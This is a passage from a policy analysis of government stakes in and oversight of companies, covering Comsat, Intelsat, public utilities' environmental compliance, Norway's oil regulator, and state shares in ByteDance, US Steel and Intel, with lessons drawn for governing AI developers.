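Breslow said that Comsat's presidential directors owed the same fiduciary duty as everyone else on the board. Charles Elson, a specialist in corporate governance, called this position a "fiduciary bind" in an article on the website of the law firm Young Conaway (2017). The government that appoints a director expects political results, but if pursuing them costs the company money, the other shareholders can sue the director. Elson considered the conflict impossible to resolve. That seems too strong for public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but even there a presidential director would serve the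 company's stated purpose, not the president's wishes.

Elson also thought that a government director changes how the rest of the board behaves, because that director represents the sovereign and not just another investor. The others might defer to the government director, who would then have more influence than one vote provides. They might also settle delicate matters before the meeting.

Passing information to the government is risky too. The law firm Honigman cites *Weinberger v. UOP*, a 1983 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court said there was no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties. Two directors of the company UOP also worked for its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information to calculate how much Signal could afford to pay for the remaining shares and did not show the result to UOP's independent directors. A government director who quietly gave an agency confidential test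 results so it could act against the company might face a similar accusation. Delaware courts do allow some sharing with the investor who chose a director, particularly when the company understood from the start that the director represented that investor.

A statute could specify what a government director must report and to whom. Without such a provision, the government directors in Sanders's bill would have to work out for themselves how much they could tell officials. Comsat's Act more simply required the company itself to report to the president and Congress every year.

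A government could avoid being outvoted by appointing most of the board, but this may change the company's legal position. In *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting a political billboard. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for the purposes of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Congress had created Amtrak by special law to pursue public goals and had permanently reserved the power to appoint most of its directors. Congress had also stated in Amtrak's statute, as it had in Comsat's, that the company was not a government agency, but this statement could not override the Constitution. If Congress set up an AI company on the same terms, users could bring First Amendment claims when its models refused to produce political content.

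### How Intelsat's members shared control

The United States could have built satellites alone, but it needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory. In August 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to form Intelsat. Members invested capital, on which they received a return, and paid for the service they used. They also had free access to the project's inventions and technical data. A state body ran telecommunications in most of these countries, but the United States took part through Comsat.

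Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States got about 60%. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which protected the other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay an American plan on these matters for 60 days but could not block it if the other three countries agreed. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

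Comsat's position was awkward because it managed the system for all the members while also casting the largest vote. Until 1973, its shareholders also included AT&T, its main customer. The other governments had accepted this arrangement only temporarily. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and moving management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979.

American power in Intelsat came from control of launches as well as votes. Almost any country outside the Soviet bloc that wanted a communications satellite in the 1960s needed an American rocket, and from 1965 a presidential directive prohibited launches from the United States for systems outside Intelsat. This control weakened as alternatives appeared. Europe had its own Ariane rocket by 1979, President Reagan allowed American competitors in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.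 Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. It had lasted 37 years as an intergovernmental organisation, though for much of that time its members had no alternative.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought argues that Intelsat is a useful precedent for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought points out that AGI would mainly be a commercial technology, as satellites were. Writers on an international AGI project usually look instead to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Intelsat is also evidence that the United States may share control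 of something it could build alone if the partnership brings enough benefits.

Congress passed the Comsat law in August 1962, before the administration had given much thought to the international side, and the partners signed two years later. The paper draws a practical lesson from this speed, which the partners achieved by keeping the group small and leaving the hardest arguments for the permanent agreements. The United States had strong influence over the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and accepted that it would have less afterwards.

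In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought used this history to propose a design, which it presents as work in progress. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips. It would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Releasing a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), deploying a model or changing its basic goals would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

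These founders would have much more power to stop AI development than Intelsat's members had over satellites. Intelsat's members argued about contracts and prices, but they all wanted a working system soon and never had to decide whether a satellite was too dangerous to switch on. Their unanimity in the 1960s is therefore weak evidence of how governments would vote on an AI model that half of them feared and the other half wanted before China had one.

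Military secrecy would also cause more trouble for AI than it did for Intelsat. Armed forces built their own classified satellites and left Intelsat to run the commercial ones, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from the military systems. Military and commercial uses are harder to separate in a highly capable AI model, because the same model could write business software and plan cyberattacks. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse to share such a model, and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies. But the other partners would then have to vote on the model's safety without being able to examine it.

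The United States could also stop obeying the rules. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil, and a treaty vote would not physically prevent a president from seizing them. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres, and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock a model. It proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". These measures would be a real check if they worked, but they would have to keep working against the government whose police and army surrounded the buildings.

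The United States might not want the bargain. In the 1960s it expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it lost little by promising to give up votes later. If AI helps its owner build better AI, the American lead could grow, and waiting would look more attractive than sharing. Washington also controlled the rockets in the 1960s, whereas it would have to buy out today's AI companies or compel them to join. But the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies to make advanced chips, which gives its allies more to bargain with than they had in 1964.

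Forethought supports the idea only tentatively, and it worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating so much power in one project. Members would earn returns on their shares. Countries outside the project would also receive some equity if they agreed not to train frontier models, which is meant to discourage them from stealing models or racing ahead. This raises a problem familiar from the Atomic Energy Commission, because nearly every government in a position to object to the project's risks would be making money from it.

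## Power plants, water systems and oil: whether public owners obey safety rules

Power plants, hospitals and water systems are better evidence of how public owners usually behave than the Atomic Energy Commission or Comsat, which are single cases and cannot show what is usual. The United States has thousands of these facilities, some public and some private, under the same environmental laws. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that the public ones broke the rules somewhat more often than the private ones and were less likely to pay a fine when they did.

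### Violations under two environmental laws

Konisky and Teodoro took most of their data from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which shares enforcement with the states. Their Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Their Safe Drinking Water Act records, from 2010 to 2013, covered 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities.

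A simple count of violations could mislead, since public facilities might be older or serve poorer places. The researchers therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They accounted for each facility's size, its past violations and penalties, and its county's income, unemployment and racial make-up, as well as differences between states and between years.

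| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching the Clean Air Act during the year | About 1 percentage point more likely (a 9% increase) | Yes |
| High-priority violation of the Clean Air Act | About 1 percentage point more likely (a 20% increase) | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations per year | 0.02 more per utility (14%) | Yes |
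| Drinking-water monitoring violations per year | 0.18 more per utility (29%) | Yes |
| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after a Clean Air Act violation | About 5 percentage points less likely (a 20% decrease) | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking-water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in air pollution are small. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke the rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase means that about one more facility in every hundred did so.

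The gap in monitoring violations deserves more attention. A utility commits a monitoring violation when its staff fail to take water samples on time, analyse them properly, report problems quickly or tell the public about them. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better guide to the owner's influence than health violations, which can result from river pollution outside the manager's control. Monitoring violations also matter more for oversight, because a regulator relies on the utility's own tests to learn what is in the water.

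These findings call for caution. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air-pollution analysis to large facilities of every kind, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the great variety of facilities in the larger group. Wallsten and Kosec's earlier comparison of water systems, from 2008, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its figures broadly agree with theirs after allowing for the different methods. Governments also tend to end up with the services that private companies do not want, and the regression may not have accounted for everything that makes those services harder to run.

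### Why fines work badly on public owners

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation starts with how owners pay for compliance. A private water company that needs new treatment equipment can usually recover the cost from its customers by formally asking the commission that sets its prices for an increase. A city's water department pays the same for the equipment, but its managers must persuade elected officials to raise water bills or taxes, and voters may punish those officials for it.

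Public managers have less to lose than private managers from breaking the rules. In a short policy brief, *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) pointed out that a fine on a public agency penalises the same public that the regulator serves. A regulator also cannot plausibly threaten to close a city's only water supply or put the US Navy out of business.

Public owners also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite two environmental laws that blocked it. It lost before administrators and in the courts, but then Congress exempted the dam. Regulators have less reason to start such a fight if they expect to lose it. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

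This account is plausible, but Konisky and Teodoro counted violations and penalties, not budget fights or calls to friendly politicians. The evidence for the political part of the account comes mainly from case studies, often of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their data also offer little evidence about governments that regulate their own investments. Local governments owned about 95% of the public water utilities and 87% of the public power plants, while the EPA and the states enforced the rules, so the regulator seldom had a financial stake in the facility. If regulators are lenient with other governments' facilities, they may be even more lenient with companies whose profits go to their own treasury.

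Konisky cautioned against reading the results as a simple case for selling public utilities. He said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. The policy brief also suggested subsidies to help public agencies comply, and different incentives for the officials who regulate them.

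### The profit motive and the nuclear plant sales

Supporters of public ownership can reply that a private owner has a motive to cut corners that a public owner lacks. The private owner keeps whatever it saves on maintenance. If poor maintenance leads to a disaster, its shareholders can lose only what they invested, and the public bears the rest of the cost. A government that owned the plant would have to pay for both the maintenance and the disaster.

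This is a serious argument about catastrophes, where the gap between the owner's losses and everyone else's is widest. But elected governments can take such risks too. Voters across a region benefit from a nuclear plant's cheap electricity, while the people living near it bear most of the danger. On routine rules, Konisky and Teodoro found no sign that lacking a profit motive made public managers more careful.

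Sales of American nuclear reactors made it possible to see what happens when the profit motive gets stronger. Beginning in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012). The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold electricity in competitive markets and kept the profit if they ran a reactor well. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

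Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities had sold with the change at those they had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any nationwide trend, such as better equipment or stricter inspectors, that affected both groups equally. Hausman looked at unplanned changes in power that indicated a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the reactors that had been sold. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but safety had at least not got worse.

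The reactors also ran more of the time, which should have given them more chances to go wrong. Davis and Wolfram found that operating efficiency rose by about 10%, mainly because outages became rarer and shorter. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggested that the desire to avoid lost profits explained the improvements in both safety and efficiency. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so each day offline meant a large loss of profit, and a safety incident could keep a plant offline for a long time. Utilities that could recover their costs through regulated prices had less to lose. The sales also concentrated the industry, with three companies coming to control more than a third of its capacity, so another possible explanation is that companies with many reactors were better at running them.

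Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The estimated benefit was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in the same journal, in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither found that safety had declined.

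The sellers were investor-owned utilities, as Karney (2019) noted in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, so the reactors passed from one kind of private owner to another. Hausman's results are evidence against the idea that a stronger profit motive must make a dangerous plant less safe, but they do not compare private plants with state-run ones.

Hausman also thought the result depended on a strict regulator with the power to shut down unsafe plants. Without that threat, an unsafe reactor could have kept earning money. An owner about to close a plant might also skip repairs, since it would have no future profits to protect.

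Later research on nuclear power suggests that regulators affect both safety and the figures that measure it. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American plants far from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors, and that this partly explained differences in safety performance. In France, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring led reactor managers to report incidents more faithfully but did not make them take more care. A plant may therefore have more recorded incidents because its managers report them more faithfully, not because it is more dangerous. Konisky and Teodoro had the same problem because some pollution goes undetected, but simplified models that allowed for this gave similar results.

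### Norway's separate oil institutions

Norway tried to keep the benefits of a state company without letting the company police itself. In 1972 it founded Statoil, now Equinor, as its national oil company. A ministry set policy, and a new technical agency, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, advised the ministry and supervised all oil companies in Norwegian waters, including Statoil. Development agencies later recommended this three-way division to other countries as the "Norwegian model".

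Norway did not set up a separate safety regulator for another three decades. Parliament had made the directorate responsible for both safety and the management of oil resources, according to *Dialogue* (2022), the journal of Havtil, Norway's present safety regulator. This was a milder form of the double role that had led the United States to split up the Atomic Energy Commission. At the end of 2002 the government decided to divide the directorate, and the Petroleum Safety Authority began work on 1 January 2004 (Havtil, *Our history*). It reports to the labour ministry rather than the petroleum ministry, and its powers include issuing orders, imposing fines and shutting down operations (Havtil, *Safety and Responsibility*).

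The formal boundaries did not keep Statoil out of politics. Its first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, was an experienced Labour politician. Under him, the company used its political influence to win special advantages when the government allocated areas for drilling, according to Thurber and Istad's *Norway's Evolving Champion*. State backing also meant that Statoil suffered few consequences when it failed. This freed its engineers to develop new technology, but the company sometimes ran far over budget.

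Thurber and Istad also credit civil servants and party rivalry with keeping Statoil in check. Norwegian civil servants made a deliberate effort to learn about petroleum themselves, so they did not have to rely on what the company told them. Socialist and conservative parties competed for power, and their rivalry helped preserve competition from foreign and other Norwegian oil companies. The government had also begun with unusual priorities for an oil producer, caring more about keeping control of the industry than about getting as much money as possible from it.

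Even a separate safety regulator with strong legal powers can be too trusting. In 2019 Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, criticised the Petroleum Safety Authority in its *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment*. It found that the authority generally followed up accidents and reports of concern well. But in the cases it examined, supervision had only a limited effect on how companies handled safety, and the authority had let the Goliat oil platform start operating before its safety was properly assured. The authority's director general, Anne Myhrvold, said in Havtil's *Honestly speaking* that the finding of limited impact was tough to read. Because the auditor chose particular cases, its report cannot show whether Norwegian platforms became safer after 2004.

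### When separating owner and regulator helps

In *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) examined ten oil-producing countries to see whether Norway's separation of its oil company, ministry and regulator worked elsewhere. They judged each country's oil sector on performance rather than safety. They concluded that a country could succeed without this separation. Separation had worked in countries with both capable institutions and strong political competition.

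Both conditions make sense, because a regulator without skilled staff cannot check what the state company tells it, and leaders who expect to stay in power indefinitely have little reason to let a regulator embarrass a company they control. Leaders without serious rivals often managed adequately with a single body that produced and regulated oil, although Thurber and colleagues warned that this might not survive a change in politics.

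Where skilled officials were scarce, putting them all in one organisation sometimes worked better than spreading them across three. The hardest cases were countries with lively political competition but weak institutions, where nobody could control the whole sector and separation was difficult to put into practice. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, gave Nigeria as an example.

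*Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* (Heller and Marcel, 2012) looked more closely at countries with few trained officials. These countries had technical success with a dominant state oil company partly because such companies could often set their own salaries and promote people on merit, which attracted experts the civil service could not. But giving the company too much power could make it less accountable. Some governments planned to concentrate power first and divide it later, but Heller and Marcel thought this would work only if other institutions had become strong enough by then to hold the company to account.

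In *Managing petroleum sector performance*, Doric and Dimovski (2018) defended separation more firmly. They studied ten European countries and concluded that it improved the oil sector's performance. They also cited an estimate by Kemal (2016) that a country raises its domestic income by around 10% when it creates a separate regulator and limits its national oil company to commercial activities. But they chose countries with similar, fairly stable institutions, where Thurber and colleagues would have expected separation to help, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

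Good technical performance is also weak evidence of good oversight. NRGI, a group that studies how countries govern natural resources, rated Saudi Aramco high on meeting its government's technical and economic goals but weak on public accountability. It rated Mexico's Pemex low on meeting its government's goals but satisfactory on accountability. A government could own a very successful AI company and still leave the public unable to find out what the company was doing.

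### What carries over to AI companies

Part of Konisky and Teodoro's explanation depends on monopoly, and AI companies have rivals. If a regulator blocked OpenAI's next model, customers could switch to Anthropic or Google, whereas people cannot switch to another water supplier. A regulator's threat to stop a company is therefore more believable in AI than in water supply. The threat would be less believable if the government merged the leading AI companies into a single national project, or if the armed forces came to depend on one company's models.

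Unlike a city water department, a partly public AI company could pay for safety testing with money from investors and customers, without needing a vote. Fines would also still have some deterrent effect, because private shareholders would bear part of them. But a company unhappy with its regulator could complain to the officials who held its shares, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority went to Congress over its dam.

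The nuclear sales are less reassuring when applied to AI. A reactor's owner lost money whenever a safety problem forced a shutdown, so caution was often profitable. In AI, caution can cost money directly, because a company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could also fall on people who never did business with its developer.

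Public ownership might relieve that commercial pressure, but only if the government were willing to move more slowly than its competitors. Norway could put control ahead of revenue because its oil would still be there the following year, but a government that believed it was racing China would not feel free to wait.

Rare disasters are the largest gap in the evidence. Regulators can count late reports and missed water tests, and they could count similar failures by AI developers, but nobody can measure the annual rate of catastrophes that have not happened. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents also had a lower risk of a major accident. That assumption is reasonable for reactors, which engineers have studied for decades, but weaker for AI. A developer could file every report on time and still train a model that it could not control. But missing reports would be a bad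 sign, since officials cannot judge risks that a company has not disclosed.

The United States has the political competition that Thurber and colleagues considered important, but it may lack enough expertise in government, because AI companies can pay researchers far more than a federal agency can. That creates the temptation Heller and Marcel described in oil, to leave the checking to the company where the experts already work. Norway's civil servants avoided some of this dependence by building their own knowledge early. A government that bought into AI companies before doing the same would rely on those companies to tell it whether its investment was safe.

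## Small stakes in China's internet companies, US Steel and Intel

A government that buys shares in a company can bargain for information and vetoes as well as profit, even with a small stake. The Chinese state owns about 1% of a unit of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and appoints one of that unit's three directors. President Trump holds a single special share in US Steel that lets him stop the company from closing a mill. The US government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, worth tens of billions of dollars, but has promised to vote as Intel's board recommends on almost everything.

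### China's 1% stakes

The term "golden share" dates from the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to keep a say in the British state companies it was selling, according to Fortune (2025). China has applied the idea to privately founded internet companies. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered all providers of online news to adopt a "special management" system. Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024) traces this system to guidance from Xi Jinping in 2013. Under the system, a state-backed investor buys around 1% of a company that runs a media business and receives rights that an ordinary 1% shareholder would not have.

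Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, took such an investor in April 2020. Yang and Goh (2021) found the terms in Weibo's filing with the American securities regulator. The investor bought 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology, a key Weibo unit, and could appoint one of the unit's three directors. The investor belonged to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the finance ministry and Weibo's regulator, the CAC, had set up in 2016.

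ByteDance's deal followed on 30 April 2021, when WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a domestic operating unit. The buyer appointed an official named Wu Shugang to the unit's three-member board. BusinessLive's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) identified the buyer's three owners as the same internet fund, the party-controlled broadcaster China Media Group, and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The two sides had agreed the sale in late 2019, according to a Reuters report cited in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

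The Chinese state paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its stake in the ByteDance unit, according to public records cited in KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. At that price the whole unit would be worth about $31 million, which is very little for a business at the centre of one of the world's largest internet companies. The state was plainly paying for the rights that came with the shares and had little interest in the return.

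The China Project also cites a Financial Times report that Wu has a say over business strategy. Wu has only one of three votes, so this influence probably depends on special rights, the other directors' awareness of who sent Wu, or both. The state seems to have cared most about content, since one of the buyer's owners regulates online media and another produces television news. In The Information, Oster and Osawa described the purchase as part of an effort to increase oversight of all social media and news. Investors and lawyers told them to expect similar stakes in Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou, and a state-backed investor later took one in an Alibaba unit.

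How much difference the shares made is hard to tell, because China's regulators could already control what these companies published. In April 2018, well before ByteDance agreed to sell the stake, the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes, and it complied. A board seat may still let the state learn about a product and object quietly before its release.

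That advantage would be hard to measure. The ByteDance purchase came during a wider crackdown on Chinese technology companies, so a platform that became more cautious after 2021 might have been responding to its new director or to the fines its rivals were paying. A researcher could compare companies that accepted a state shareholder early with similar companies that accepted one later, under the same rules. But the state presumably bought into the companies that worried it most first, which would distort the comparison.

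The choice of subsidiary also limits what the state director can see. TikTok has suggested that the stake covers only the subsidiary behind Douyin, its Chinese counterpart, and not the international business. ByteDance and Alibaba have since become two of China's main developers of AI models, but a director of one subsidiary does not automatically learn what another is doing. How much the state can learn about AI through these seats therefore depends on which subsidiaries train and release the models. A government seat at an American AI company would have the same limit if the company split its research and products between separate legal entities.

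### The golden share in US Steel

Golden shares are rare in the United States, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) pointed out, and the one in US Steel came out of a foreign takeover. In January 2025, President Biden blocked a $14.1 billion bid for the company by Japan's Nippon Steel. Trump changed Biden's order that June. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* allowed the purchase on condition that both companies sign and follow a national security agreement with the government.

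US Steel then wrote the government's vetoes into its charter, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduced the clause in full. Without written consent, the company cannot:

- amend its charter, except as the security agreement allows;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move its legal home outside the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments it promised;
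- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or its other production sites before 18 June 2035, except temporarily or because of events beyond its control;
- ignore the government's recommendations on trade actions;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average price over six months fall below 85% of a published benchmark;
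- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from commercial loans and support for research in Japan;
- cut its employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers.

The consent requirement names Trump personally. While he is president, he or someone he designates must give consent. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce Departments must give it. Anything the company does without the required consent is void.

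The share also lets its holder appoint and remove one director. Plotinsky, a lawyer, told S&P Global that, as he understood it, the share would carry no equity and would "just be the hook to get the director". The government therefore has no financial interest in US Steel's profits, but it has more say over the company's plants and prices than most large shareholders have.

Within three months, the government had threatened to use that power. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City, Illinois, plant that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share if necessary, Fortune (2025) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. US Steel dropped the plan. In a statement carried by TribLive, the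 White House confirmed that it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

A threat was enough, so nobody had to settle what the charter meant. US Steel might have argued that a stoppage with full pay was temporary, which the charter permits. But it needed the same official's consent on nine other subjects, so it had good reasons not to fight over this one.

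The veto worked even though the government seems to have had no early warning. US Steel had already told its workers by the time Lutnick called, and Trump (2025) did not name the government's director until November, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*. The director was David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Investment Accelerator, a Commerce Department office. Late notice did little harm here because a steel mill takes weeks to wind down and the company can reverse its decision.

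Whether the veto served its stated purpose is also disputed. Trump's letter said that national security depends on US Steel's plants. The trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted by Techdirt, argued that the American armed forces need very little domestic steel and get none of it from US Steel. On that view, the government obtained a veto in the name of security and first used it to save jobs in Illinois. Nippon Steel bore the cost, since the government owns no ordinary shares that would lose value. A golden share avoids the conflict between a government's interest in profits as an owner and its duties as a regulator, but it also lets the government make expensive demands without paying for them.

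### Intel's largest and quietest shareholder

Two months after the steel takeover, the Intel deal gave the government far more stock than it had in US Steel, but far fewer rights. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out the terms of the 22 August 2025 agreement. The Commerce Department would receive up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, at an average price of $20.47, below the market price.

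In return, Intel would receive $8.87 billion, nearly all of which it already expected. About $5.7 billion was grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was due under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel issued 274.6 million shares for the grants and put the remaining 158.7 million in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrived.

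Intel gave the government no board seat and no special rights to information (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). The Commerce Department must support the board's nominees and proposals and oppose any that the board does not recommend. It can vote freely on three subjects: breaches of the deal, moves that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government, and moves that would stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. These exceptions protect the deal but would not let the government object to how Intel makes or sells its chips. Intel warned its other shareholders that the arrangement would reduce their influence, because the government would vote with the board against them.

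The agreement may even have reduced the government's control. It released Intel from its duties under the CHIPS Act grants, except those for Secure Enclave. It also removed the profit-sharing rules attached to an earlier $2.2 billion and the rules that could have forced Intel to repay that money. A grant agreement can require a company to do specific things in return for each payment, but the government's shares in Intel came with no such duties.

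The deal gives the government the most leverage through warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The warrants last five years. Intel can still sell the foundry, but exercising the warrants at the closing share price on 27 October 2026, $93.74, would have given the government a paper gain of about $17.7 billion, largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

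Intel's board did not find the offer attractive. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarised court documents, obtained by WIRED, about the week before the deal. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer and apparently the same man who later joined US Steel's board, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the directors could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. Earlier that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. Intel's lawyers now say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

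Since then, the government's clearest influence has been on Intel's customers. In August 2025, Trump and Lutnick held talks with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about sparing Apple from a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. They urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). Trump announced a supply deal between the two companies the following June, and Intel's shares rose 11% that day. Apple may also have had commercial reasons, since Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026) linked Intel's recovery to a global chip shortage.

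Patterson and Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, described similar calls from Lutnick to other technology leaders, including Elon Musk. The government could have used tariffs and phone calls to help Intel without owning shares, although a large stake gave officials another reason to try.

Examples of the government changing Intel's decisions are harder to find. Mallaby thought that Intel had cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal, although creating jobs was one of the CHIPS Act's stated goals. The government did not stop those cuts, and the agreement gave it no power to do so. If the government's aim was to strengthen an American alternative to Taiwanese chipmakers, the rise in Intel's share price counts as a success, but Mallaby could not find a clear account of its aims.

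A court may overturn the government's stake in Intel. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in April 2026, alleging that the board gave in to extortion and that only Congress can authorise the government to part-own a public company (*Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026, docket on Justia). A hearing is due on 10 December. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former assistant secretary of defence, welcomed the case in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, saying that the administration was stretching federal law and that Intel's shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do. According to Patterson, a bill to renew the Defense Production Act would approve such investments retroactively.

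### How many companies the government part-owns

Intel is the largest holding in a US government portfolio that covered about 40 companies by late October 2026. The government publishes no official list, so the figure comes from think tanks. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the Cato Institute counted 40 and the Council on Foreign Relations counted 43.

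The totals differ mainly because the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once and leaves out investments by the Development Finance Corporation, while the Council on Foreign Relations counts deals and includes those investments. The corporation is a federal development bank that Congress has expressly allowed to buy shares. Cato's count does include warrants and the US Steel golden share. Both totals include agreements that are not yet final, so the government already holds shares in fewer companies than either total suggests.

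Figures also go out of date quickly. Roytburg reported 30 deals on 26 July 2026, using the Council's tracker. Four days later, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) put the total at 37, worth $27.6 billion, after the number of Commerce Department deals rose from 17 to 24.

Many of the stakes give the government little control. When the Commerce Department announced research awards to four companies in October, it described the shares it would take in each as "minority, non-controlling, non-voting". No one watches the portfolio as a whole, either. Congress set up a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits for the bank and company rescues of 2008, but Roytburg found nothing comparable for the current stakes. Some of the companies are private and file no public accounts with the securities regulator, so outsiders cannot check the terms.

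Trump also has a personal interest in Intel. Ethics filings show that accounts in his name began buying its shares in March 2026. The White House says his children manage the assets through a trust, and Roytburg noted that nobody had alleged insider trading. Still, Trump has more power than any other official to help Intel, and he may gain personally when its share price rises.

### Rights matter more than size

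| | ByteDance unit | US Steel | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | 1% | One special share with no ordinary equity | About 10% |
| Board seat | One of three | One | None |
| Veto | None published; a reported say over strategy | Ten kinds of decision | None, but warrants make it costly to give up the foundry |
| Information | What reaches the unit's board | Board papers and requests for consent | No special rights |
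| Known use | Hard to separate from regulation | Kept the Granite City plant open | Officials looked for customers for Intel |

Of these governments, the United States has the most valuable stake, in Intel, but the least formal control and the most serious conflict of interest. Its holding was worth about $40.6 billion at Intel's price in late October, by Ehsan's calculation. The Chinese investors paid only 2 million yuan for their share of the ByteDance unit, so they have almost nothing to lose financially by restraining it. A government that wants oversight would do better to ask for a small stake with strong rights than a large one without them.

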